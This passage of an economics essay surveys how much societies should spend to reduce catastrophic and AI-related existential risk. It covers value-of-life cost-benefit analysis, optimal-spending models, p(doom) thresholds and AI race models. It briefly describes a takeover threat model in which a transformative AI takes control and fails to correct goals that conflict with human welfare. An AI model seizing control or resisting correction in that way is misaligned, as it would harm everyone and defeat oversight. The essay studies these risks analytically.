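A society that builds or already lives with a dangerous technology has to decide how much to spend on making it safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner solve this problem in theory for a planner, but a finance ministry needs a dollar figure. To estimate one, economists usually start from what people will pay to lower their own risk of dying.

### Pricing a small change in risk

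Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, and economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. American agencies estimate it mainly from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. For 2021, the US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. Few people would accept $10 million for certain death, so the figure is a guide only to small risks.

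The value of making a catastrophe less likely is then

population × fall in probability × share of people killed × value of a statistical life

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* applies this method to the United States. It defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, which is at least five ninths of the world's population over the coming decade. It proposes a ten-year package that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. If the package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it saves about 181,500 of 330 million American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Assuming that the benefit comes only at the end of the decade, its present value is $646 billion at a discount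 rate of 7% a year.

The package would cost less than $400 billion, so it passes the test even with a low value of life and a high discount rate. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive. The benefits would be over 20 times the cost with the Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of a life, a 3% discount rate and a fall in risk of half a percentage point, which Shulman and Thornley think more realistic.

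The weakest estimate is how much the package would reduce risk. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds like ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, but they have no measurements to support the claim. The package would break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. They put the total risk for the decade at about 1.85%, based on Ord's estimates, so the package would have to remove about a thirtieth of the risk to break even. If the true risk were a tenth as high, it would have to remove about a third.

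They have a better argument for biosecurity, which accounts for about 94% of the costs they list. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost. This argument doesn't require guessing the odds of an unprecedented event. AI safety would cost at most $10 billion over the decade, so it would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

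### How much longtermism adds

Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, often want governments to spend more than this. Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy based on the overwhelming importance of future generations would require extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and that no democracy would keep it. They claim that spending guided by ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because it would fund the most effective measures.

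Each further safety measure also reduces risk by less. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does. The overall risk is 1%. Suppose also that safer laboratory research would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point, but once one was in place, adding the other would remove only a quarter of a point.

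The main exception is refuges from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, since these would save hardly anyone now alive. Shulman and Thornley think governments should spend as much on refuges as citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each per year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

Shulman and Thornley's claim that longtermism adds little is about risk, however, and doesn't address how much the remaining risk matters. By Bostrom's arithmetic, if the future lasts a billion years, lowering existential risk by a further one in 100,000 would be worth a 10,000-year delay. A longtermist could accept everything Shulman and Thornley say about diminishing returns and still want the extra spending. Their argument about what voters will tolerate is harder to answer.

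### How much to spend on AI safety

Cost-benefit analysis of a single safety package shows whether that package is worth buying, but not how much to spend on safety in total. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tries to find the optimal amount. He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States, faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, gave up nearly 4% of GDP. He concedes there is little reason to think this response was optimal.

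In his model, people spend a share s of their income on safety for T years, and then face a single gamble with whatever risk remains:

remaining risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(sT)]

Here δ₀ is the risk of extinction without any spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, and ξ, the effectiveness of spending, is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, T is 10 years and γ is 2. The baseline values a statistical life at $10 million, about 180 times the average American's annual consumption, and gives no weight to future generations.

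Optimal spending in the baseline is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows how the results change when Jones varies one assumption at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Risk starts at 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
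| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

The optimal amount to spend on safety is highest when spending is moderately effective, because ineffective spending isn't worth much money and very effective spending needs less of it. Counting one future generation of equal size nearly doubles the optimal amount but reduces risk by only another tenth of a percentage point. This fits Shulman and Thornley's claim about longtermism, although Jones's formula assumes diminishing returns from the start.

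Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including an initial risk between zero and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. Spending nothing is optimal when the risk is small or when money does little to reduce it. In the baseline, optimal spending would fall to zero if either φ or ξ were cut to a fifth of its value, or if the initial risk were lowered to 0.1%.

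These percentages look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. He calculates that people would give up 60% of one year's GDP to eliminate all the risk that money can remove. But 15.8% a year for ten years adds up to 158% of a year's GDP, and eliminates only two thirds of that risk. The mismatch seems to arise because the March 2025 version of the model calculates the fall in risk from ten years of spending but subtracts only one year's lost consumption.

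If people bear the cost in all ten years, the best baseline spending is zero, and it rises above zero only if the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. The best spending is about 8% of GDP a year at a risk of 5%, and about 16% at a risk of 10%. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Heavy spending is therefore still defensible, but only if we use the researchers' guesses about the risk instead of Jones's more cautious 1%.

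How much to give up also depends on what the money achieves, and the two studies differ widely on this. In Jones's baseline, spending $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume that the same amount would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, about twenty times as much. Their package covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, which could explain some of the gap, but neither figure comes from data.

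In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a set of slides from October, Jones (2025) gives a lower figure. He says it is easy to justify spending a third of 1% of American GDP, or about $100 billion. With the baseline's risk and effectiveness, the benefits of even that spending would be less than its full cost. With Shulman and Thornley's effectiveness, they would be several times the cost. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the research for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number is.

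### When a planner would not build the technology

Jones assumes that someone will build advanced AI. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, examines when a planner acting for everyone would prefer not to build it. They compare an economy that people control, growing at 1.75% a year, with an AI-run economy that could grow at up to 40% a year, but where the AI might kill everyone.

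The middle column of the table gives the highest risk of immediate extinction that the planner would accept with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate. Its figures come from the tables in the April 2026 version. For a gamma of 1.5, the text of that version gives 0.0028%, but the table shows 0.28%. The last column repeats the calculation with a different value of life.

| Gamma | Published result | If a year of life is worth six years' consumption |
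|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

When gamma is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling, and the planner has little reason to gamble if people are already close to it. How close they are depends on the level of consumption at which life stops being worth living. The published results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that level. A year of life would then be worth about 430 years' consumption if gamma is 1.5, and 47,000 years' consumption if gamma is 2. Jones's figure in *The A.I. Dilemma*, based on what Americans pay to avoid danger, is about six years' consumption. The planner therefore refuses nearly all risk mostly because the results imply an implausibly high value of life.

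*The Economics of p(doom)* also considers an AI that is certain to kill everyone, but only after a delay. With a gamma of 1.5 and the same growth and discount rates, the planner would build it only if extinction were at least 196 years away. The minimum delay is about 63 years if a year of life is worth six years' consumption. In another case, the danger keeps rising with consumption and the AI does nothing to reduce it. With gamma at 1.5 or 2, the planner would then build the AI only if consumption had almost no effect on the danger.

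Even the more tolerant limits of 8% and 16% would rule out AI for someone who puts the risk at one half. But estimates of the risk differ so widely that the limits do little to settle whether to accept it. Growiec and Prettner list public estimates from below 0.01% to above 95%. They break the risk into four questions: whether transformative AI arrives, whether it takes control, whether its aims conflict with human welfare, and, if they don't at first, whether it fails to correct them when they go wrong later. If each has a probability of one half, the total risk is 19%. They chose several such sets of probabilities to match well-known people's totals, so the breakdown shows where those people might disagree but doesn't make any of the totals more credible.

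### Why several catastrophes change the sum

A government that assessed AI, pandemics and nuclear war one at a time could approve every project and spend too much overall. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) explain why with an example in which two catastrophes are certain to happen at the same future date, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both today and at that date. With gamma at 2 and no discounting, society would give up as much as 40% to prevent one while still facing the other, so each project looks worthwhile on its own.

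But society would give up only 60% to prevent both, not 80%. Paying for the first project leaves people poorer, so the second payment hurts more. The best choice is to prevent one catastrophe and endure the other, even though preventing both would be better than preventing neither.

To find the general rule, let w be the largest share of consumption that society would give up to prevent a catastrophe, and τ the share that preventing it actually costs. Martin and Pindyck convert both into changes in wellbeing:

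B = (1 − w)^(1−γ) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1−γ) − 1

Society should choose the set of projects with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of the (1 + K)s)

The benefits of preventing different catastrophes add up, while the costs multiply. Once society has decided to prevent the first catastrophe, preventing the second is worthwhile only if its ratio of benefit to cost, B₂ ÷ K₂, exceeds 1 + B₁ instead of 1. In the example, the ratio is 1.24 and would have to exceed 1.67, so the second catastrophe is not worth preventing.

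The same thing can happen with many small projects. If society faces many catastrophes, and preventing each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, it should prevent 17 of them when gamma is 2 but only six when gamma is 4. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about 0.14% of GDP a year, so it avoids this problem. Spending 8% or 16% of GDP on AI safety alone would mean that every other project needed a larger benefit to justify its cost.

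In Martin and Pindyck's model, a richer society does not spend a larger share of its consumption on safety. They measure both the damage from a catastrophe and the cost of preventing it as fractions of consumption, and with a constant gamma people make the same trade-off between those fractions at every level of income. Safety is a luxury in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model because the catastrophe kills people instead of reducing their consumption. The existential risk Kuznets curve therefore depends on what the catastrophe destroys. If it destroyed only a fraction of people's wealth, getting richer would give them no reason to spend a larger share on preventing it, unless prevention had a fixed price that became easier to afford with growth.

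Extinction also reverses another of Martin and Pindyck's results. They find that, when gamma is above 1, the threat of a second catastrophe makes it more valuable to prevent the first, because the second may make people poorer, and poorer people are hurt more by each further loss. But if another danger has an even chance of killing everyone anyway, preventing extinction from the first saves only half as much future life on average.

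### Whether extinction is the sum of its deaths

Measuring every catastrophe as lost consumption can also imply that society should give up almost everything to avoid even a small chance of disaster. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman, writing about climate change, proved what he called the dismal theorem. When gamma is above 1, wellbeing falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the probability of an outcome falls too slowly as the outcome gets worse, the expected loss is infinite.

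Suppose gamma is 2 and a disaster might cut consumption to a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, with each outcome half as likely as the one before. Each step roughly doubles the loss of wellbeing and halves its probability, so it adds about the same amount to the expected loss. Because the steps never end, the expected loss is infinite. Martin and Pindyck avoid this by assuming that expected wellbeing is finite. Jones avoids it by treating death as a finite loss, based on the value of a statistical life. That makes the calculation possible, but the loss assigned to extinction then depends on how people behave towards small risks to themselves.

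Adding up individual risks also treats extinction as no worse than the same expected number of deaths without extinction, and Jones acknowledged in *The A.I. Dilemma* that many people disagree. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when people were prompted to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than today. *The Economics of p(doom)* adds an evolutionary reason for treating shared risk differently, which is that a population can replace members who die unless they all die at once.

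For people who hold these views, the sum of deaths understates the harm of extinction, so government spending based on it would be too low. For someone with a strict person-affecting view, the sum may be about right. Analysts can account for this disagreement in a cost-benefit analysis only by asking citizens what they would pay for humanity's survival beyond their own, as Shulman and Thornley propose for refuges.

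## Why firms and states underinvest in survival

Shulman and Thornley estimate how much safety a government should buy if it acts in its citizens' interests. How much safety people actually get depends on companies, ministers and voters, who each weigh only some of the costs and benefits. Growth crowds out survival when companies and governments devote less to safety than the people affected would choose if they weighed every cost and benefit.

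Knowingly accepting a risk is different from underinvesting in survival. In Jones's stopping model, people with log utility use a dangerous AI until the cumulative chance of extinction reaches one in three. That may be reckless, but the people who choose it also bear the danger and enjoy the gains. If a company's owners took the same gamble because they would keep most of the profits, they would be imposing it on billions of people who might have refused. Judging whether growth has crowded out safety therefore requires knowing who chose the risk and whose losses they counted, as well as how large the risk is.

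### Whose losses count

Leigh sets out the economics in his Giblin Lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He writes the probability of extinction as p(A, D). A is the stock of dangerous capability, such as cheap DNA synthesis or highly autonomous AI. D is the stock of defensive capacity, such as disease surveillance or research on keeping AI under control. The probability rises with A and falls with D, so an effort M to reduce risk can work in two ways:

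dp/dM = (∂p/∂A × ∂A/∂M) + (∂p/∂D × ∂D/∂M)

The part before the plus sign is the effect of holding back dangerous capability, and the part after it is the effect of building defences. Leigh argues that both receive too little effort, because whoever pays for M gets only a fraction of the benefit.

Most of the people with a stake in survival may not have been born yet. They cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue, so their interests affect policy only to the extent that people alive today care about them. On a strict person-affecting view, this reason for underinvestment disappears. Leigh's other reasons apply even if only the present generation counts.

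States underinvest in survival partly because it is a global public good, meaning that every country benefits from it whether or not it has paid. Suppose a country of 400 million people, 5% of a world population of eight billion, considers a programme that would lower the chance of human extinction by one in 100,000. In expectation the programme saves 80,000 lives, 4,000 of them at home. At $5 million a life, it is worth $400 billion to the world and $20 billion to the country. If it costs $30 billion, a government that counts only its own citizens will reject it, even though the worldwide benefit is more than thirteen times the cost.

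Twenty countries that each get a twentieth of the benefit from safety spending would together still spend too little. Suppose each doubling of world spending on safety removes the same amount of risk, so that an extra dollar does half as much good when the total is twice as large. A world government would keep spending until one more dollar brought a dollar of benefit worldwide. A single country stops when one more dollar brings a dollar of benefit at home, which is $20 worldwide. At that point, total spending is a twentieth of what the world government would choose. The combined spending of all twenty countries stops at the same total, because each country spends less when the others spend more.

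In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, where one planner decides for the whole world, humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. If twenty equal countries each chose their own safety spending, the chance would be roughly 2% under the same equations. The hazard would peak about 135 years from now rather than 25. It would still fall eventually, so free-riding does not overturn the claim that growth leads to safety, but it makes survival much less likely.

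Leigh also blames incentives to innovate. A company that builds a more capable AI model or a faster way to synthesise DNA earns profits from it, while the danger falls on everyone. Defensive work often benefits rivals and later generations more than the company that pays for it. But inventors rarely keep all the benefits of an invention either. If a company received 5% of the worldwide gains from a technology and bore 5% of the worldwide harm, it would make the same choice as a government that counted all the gains and harms. It takes on too much risk only when its share of the gains is larger than its share of the harm. Competition can create that imbalance, because profits taken from a rival are a gain to the company but not to the world.

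### Little credit and poor estimates

Successful prevention is hard to see. If a government halves a 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe, the chance that this prevents one during a four-year term is about 0.2%, and even then nobody would know. Responding to a disaster is far more visible. Voters have little reason to correct this, since studying existential risk takes time and one vote is very unlikely to change policy.

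In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh lists SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika as warnings that came before COVID-19. Many rich countries still entered 2020 without enough protective equipment or tests. This failure is better evidence that politicians neglect prevention than that countries free-ride or undervalue future generations, because much of the benefit of being prepared would have gone to each country's own citizens within a few years.

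Bad estimates of risk make the problem harder, but they do not necessarily lead to too little safety. Leigh notes that insurers can price the risk of house fires, which strike about one house in 300 each year, because they have long records. Nobody has a comparable record for extinction. He worries that official estimates are too low and says they may omit some dangers. Estimates could also be too high, as Thorstad believes some of Ord's are.

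When any one of several actors can go ahead alone, even unbiased mistakes make dangerous projects more likely to go ahead. Suppose five companies independently assess a project that is too risky to be worthwhile. If each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 67%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The effect reverses when any one actor can veto a project, because the most pessimistic actor then decides.

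### A race between two teams

In the cases so far, actors neglect safety because the benefits go to others. Rivalry also gives them a reason to cut it deliberately. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

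A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose two teams have e = 1 and μ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of a successful win. But if one lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of finishing first rises to 59.5%, and its chance of a successful win rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 54%. The other team has the same incentive, so they keep undercutting each other until both reach a safety level of 0.5, where a further cut would no longer improve a team's chance of a successful win. That chance is then only 25% for each team, half what it would be if both had kept complete safety, and the world has a 50% chance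 of disaster.

The general rule comes from balancing the two effects of a small cut in safety, ε. With n teams, the cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Each such win is worth s × e, the difference between succeeding and watching a rival succeed. The cut also spoils some victories the team would have had anyway, at a cost of ε/n. The two are equal when

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

Teams choose complete safety if this is at least 1. More teams and more enmity both lower safety. A larger μ raises safety, because taking fewer precautions does little to close a wide gap in ability.

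Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
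| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any hope of winning. When capabilities are public, the leader takes just enough risk to keep the runner-up from overtaking. If e is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.2, it sets its safety at 0.2. The runner-up could then overtake only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. A narrow lead is extremely dangerous because the leader then takes few precautions.

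Adding teams sometimes lowers the risk. If μ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

In this highly simplified model, teams choose their level of safety only once, so none can respond to what a rival does. By assumption, a disaster is equally bad for every team, and more safety always reduces speed at the same rate.

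### What happens when rivals can respond

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and decide when to stop developing a dangerous technology. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Roughly, a firm keeps going as long as the percentage gain in profits from further progress exceeds the chance of disaster. If another year of development would raise all later profits by 5% and carry a 2% risk, the firm continues whatever its rival does. If the risk is 8% for the same gain, the firm would rather stop, provided its rival stops too.

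If two racing firms can each see immediately when the other stops, they never go past a definite limit. If they find out too slowly, both may keep racing until disaster is certain, because a firm that stops cannot count on its rival to follow in time. The same happens if each thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops. When trust is moderate, faster monitoring can at first make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

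This only seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge is dangerous, because it concerns a different kind of knowledge. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry, but knowing that the rival will notice and respond gives it a reason to hold back.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a related model in which firms can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the danger is low, firms always race. At intermediate levels, they may race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. When the danger is high enough, only restraint is stable among the equilibria the paper considers, in which firms respond to current conditions rather than past behaviour. Hiding new capabilities until release makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger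 lead before its rival reacts.

Self-interest therefore deters firms only from risks that are large compared with their profits. In the example above, a firm would accept a 2% chance of disaster each year, although at that rate civilisation would last about 50 years on average. *Strategic Preemption* reaches an even more pessimistic conclusion.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models players who race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. This can happen if each player expects the other to race regardless. The catastrophe is then equally likely whether or not a player races, so the player's choice affects only who gets the prize.

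*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons why AI labs move too fast. They compete for commercial leadership, and each counts only part of the danger they share. In the paper's model, three racing labs pass through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen that stage to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. Removing the competition closes more than nine tenths of the gap between these probabilities if it is done first, and less if each lab has already been made to count the whole danger. The average over the two orders is 65%, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

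The 18 months and the 75% again come from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and Gan sets the strength of the contest to match that pace, so the results are only illustrative. Still, they suggest that much of the race might continue even if companies had to pay for the danger they create.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which paired participants raced each other, advancing one step with a safe move or 1.5 with an unsafe one. Unsafe moves earned more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants were no more cautious when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Both results went against the preregistered hypotheses.

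In a later analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose an unsafe move after their opponent had just made one. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe moves, though that result depended on which other factors the researchers included. These patterns fit the race models, but the researchers looked for them only after their original hypotheses had failed. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when they endanger everyone.

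### Fear of falling behind at any income

Carl Shulman, a co-author of the race model, criticised the growth models for neglecting rivalry. He objected that the 2019 draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* treats safety as a choice humanity makes together, which removes most of the problem. He argued that a planner acting for everyone would have no nuclear arsenals, because it would spend nothing on fighting nuclear wars, and would have prepared well enough after SARS to stop COVID-19. The actual world did neither. Shulman concluded that the level of consumption is not the most important factor, because states that fear conquest will pay for dangerous technology however rich they are. A contributor to the paper called his criticism persuasive.

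Greater wealth may not make a state more careful about catastrophe. Suppose a state faces a 10% chance of conquest, which would destroy half of everything it values about its future. A new weapon would lower that chance to 5% but add a 1% risk of worldwide catastrophe. The weapon reduces the state's expected loss from conquest by 2.5% of what it values and adds an expected loss of 1% from catastrophe, so the state builds it. Growth makes the state's future more valuable, but it raises both amounts in the same proportion, so the decision stays the same. If the rival then builds the same weapon, the chance of conquest returns to 10%, and both states face an extra 2% risk of catastrophe.

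Growth could still help if it made conquest less tempting or rivals less hostile. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a different argument, which depends on people valuing their own lives more as they get richer. Another participant in the *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* discussion thought that underinvestment alone might not change the paper's conclusions, but that competition between states could.

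The first nuclear test is a partial example. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) recounts that in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations were flawed, but some worry remained until the test in July 1945. Fear of a German bomb had helped drive the programme, but Germany surrendered two months before the test, so rivalry with Germany cannot explain the final decision. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in a future AI race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was to fall behind.

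### What pushes the other way

Companies can be held liable for the harm they cause, but they can't pay more than they have. A company with $500 billion in assets that runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage imposes an expected cost of $100 billion on others, but can expect to pay at most $5 billion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that companies also have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, delayed or hard to trace. After an extinction, nobody would be left to bring a claim. Liability might still reduce the danger indirectly, by making companies pay for smaller accidents that result from the same careless practices.

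A good reputation can also make safety profitable if customers can tell which products are safe. But companies can gain a reputation by being first too, which *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) counts among the advantages of winning. The paper argues that companies might cut safety until winning is barely worthwhile, even with those advantages.

Sharing the prize would weaken the incentive to race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies commitments by companies to share their profits. If the winner of a two-team race handed a third of the prize to the loser, the loser would end up half as well off as the winner, equivalent to an enmity of 0.5. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with μ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, this would cut the risk from 50% to zero. With full knowledge, it would still leave a risk of 42%.

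Regulation can bind every company in a country at once, so none has to fear losing the market to a competitor by being cautious. How much it reduces risk depends on what it regulates. In Gan's model, requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, a much smaller reduction than a common limit on speed would achieve. A lab that slows down alone also achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way. No government can impose such a rule on all countries, so states have to agree on one and check that the others are keeping it.

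National self-interest is a stronger reason to invest in survival than the public-good argument implies. The United States has only about 4% of the world's population, yet Shulman and Thornley's safety package passes a cost-benefit test even when only American lives are counted. They think governments could adopt such policies without any new moral commitment, since cost-benefit analysis is already standard. If their estimates are right, free-riding cannot be the main reason the United States has not adopted the package. Weak political incentives and doubts about the size of the risk are more likely explanations.

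Extinction would kill the company leaders who caused it, but each leader has only one life to lose. That gives them less reason for caution than the danger to everyone warrants, though some defenders of rapid AI development argue that leaders have much the same reason for caution as everyone else. Someone who values their own life at $10 billion would accept a 1% risk of death for $100 million. If that risk came from a technology that could kill everyone, the same decision would mean 80 million deaths in expectation. A leader who believes that rivals will create most of the danger has even less reason to stop, because stopping would remove only the small risk that their own company adds.

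The same defenders argue more convincingly that if AI would cure diseases and make most people much richer, the public might also choose to develop it quickly, so fast progress would not prove that anyone had neglected safety. Gan's 69 months does not answer this argument, because it is the best pace for the labs together and leaves out what customers would lose by waiting and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe. The labs have provided more direct evidence. Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favor a pause if all their competitors paused too. If they meant it, at least some of the speed comes from the race and not from a considered judgement that the benefits are worth the risk.

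## What the record shows about wealth, competition and safety

Two predictions can be partly tested against how people and companies behave. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect richer societies to give up a growing share of consumption for safety, and the race models predict that rivals will cut safety even when they know the danger. Economists have decades of data relevant to the first prediction, though nearly all of it concerns ordinary accidents and pollution. The most direct evidence on the second comes from AI companies in 2026.

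### How the value of a life rises with income

Richer people pay more to avoid a given risk of death. Economists measure how much more with an income elasticity, the percentage by which the value of a statistical life rises when income rises by 1%. An elasticity above 1 would mean that as people get richer, they give up a larger share of their income for the same protection.

Most estimates of the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life are at or below 1. *The Value of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Aldy, 2002) reviewed more than 60 studies of the extra pay that workers in ten countries receive for dangerous jobs, and put the elasticity at about 0.5 to 0.6. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) used surveys that ask people what they would pay for a lower risk. The average elasticity was between 0.94 and 1.05, or between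 0.65 and 0.80 after controlling for other factors. The elasticity was about 1.0 in poorer countries and about 0.55 in richer ones.

In *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Viscusi and Masterman (2017) calculate an average value of $107,000 per statistical life in low-income countries and $6.4 million in high-income ones. These figures come mostly from applying an income elasticity to all 189 countries with World Bank income data, so they are not separate evidence for that elasticity.

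Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model implies a much higher elasticity. In the model, a year of life is worth u(c) ÷ u′(c), where c is yearly consumption, and the elasticity works out as

elasticity = γ + c ÷ (value of a year of life)

With gamma at 1.5 and a year of life worth four years' consumption, the elasticity is 1.75. Someone who became ten times richer would then value a year of life about 42 times as highly, compared with 10 times for an elasticity of 1 and about 3.5 times for an elasticity of 0.55. Lowering the elasticity to 1 while keeping today's value of life the same would require a gamma of 0.75, which is too low for lasting survival in the model.

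This is a serious problem for the claim that safety is a luxury, but I would not say it refutes the claim. Most of these studies compare people or countries with different incomes, and a single society that grows richer over a century may behave differently.

The estimates support the claim that richer people spend more dollars on safety, though not necessarily a larger share of their income.

### Pollution as a test case

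Pollution is a closer parallel than dangerous jobs, because a society has to secure clean air collectively. The environmental Kuznets curve is the hypothesis that pollution rises with income at first, then falls once a country is rich enough. The economist David Stern finds in his review *The environmental Kuznets curve after 25 years* (2015) that the evidence for this depends heavily on the pollutant.

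Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger introduced the curve in 1991, in a study of how a North American trade agreement might affect the environment. They compared air measurements from cities around the world with national income per person. Sulfur dioxide and smoke peaked at incomes of about $4,000 to $5,000, roughly Mexico's level at the time. A 1994 study of ten indicators found similar peaks for local air pollution, but carbon dioxide and municipal waste per person kept rising with income.

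Later researchers found the curve fragile. When they measured a country's total emissions instead of the concentration in city air, emissions peaked at higher incomes, about $10,400 for sulfur dioxide in one study. Stern and a colleague then used data from a wider range of countries and put the sulfur peak above $100,000, but at $9,000 for rich countries alone. Some apparent curves may be statistical accidents, because income and emissions both drift over time. When two researchers generated unrelated data series that drifted in a similar way, they found a "Kuznets curve" in 40% of cases.

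Chow and Li (2014), in *Environmental Kuznets Curve*, claimed conclusive evidence that carbon dioxide emissions rise with income and then fall. Stern replies that the average turning point in their sample is an income of $378,000 per person, so in practice emissions keep rising with income.

To avoid some of these problems, Stern's research group compared how fast pollution and income grew over several decades. At average incomes, 1% of economic growth added about 0.85–0.9% to carbon, sulfur and industrial greenhouse gas emissions. Growth had almost no effect on fine-particle concentrations at those incomes and slightly reduced them in richer countries. Apart from the effect of growth, sulfur and industrial greenhouse gas emissions tended to fall by 1.0–1.5% a year. These emissions could therefore fall in a country growing by 1% a year, but not in one growing by 5%.

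That last result complicates the case for growth. Cleaner technology and regulation seem to account for much of the reduction in pollution, and Stern notes that poorer countries often adopt them soon after richer ones do. Many poorer countries had cut the lead in their petrol by the early 1990s. Wealth may have funded the original inventions, but countries could use them before becoming rich.

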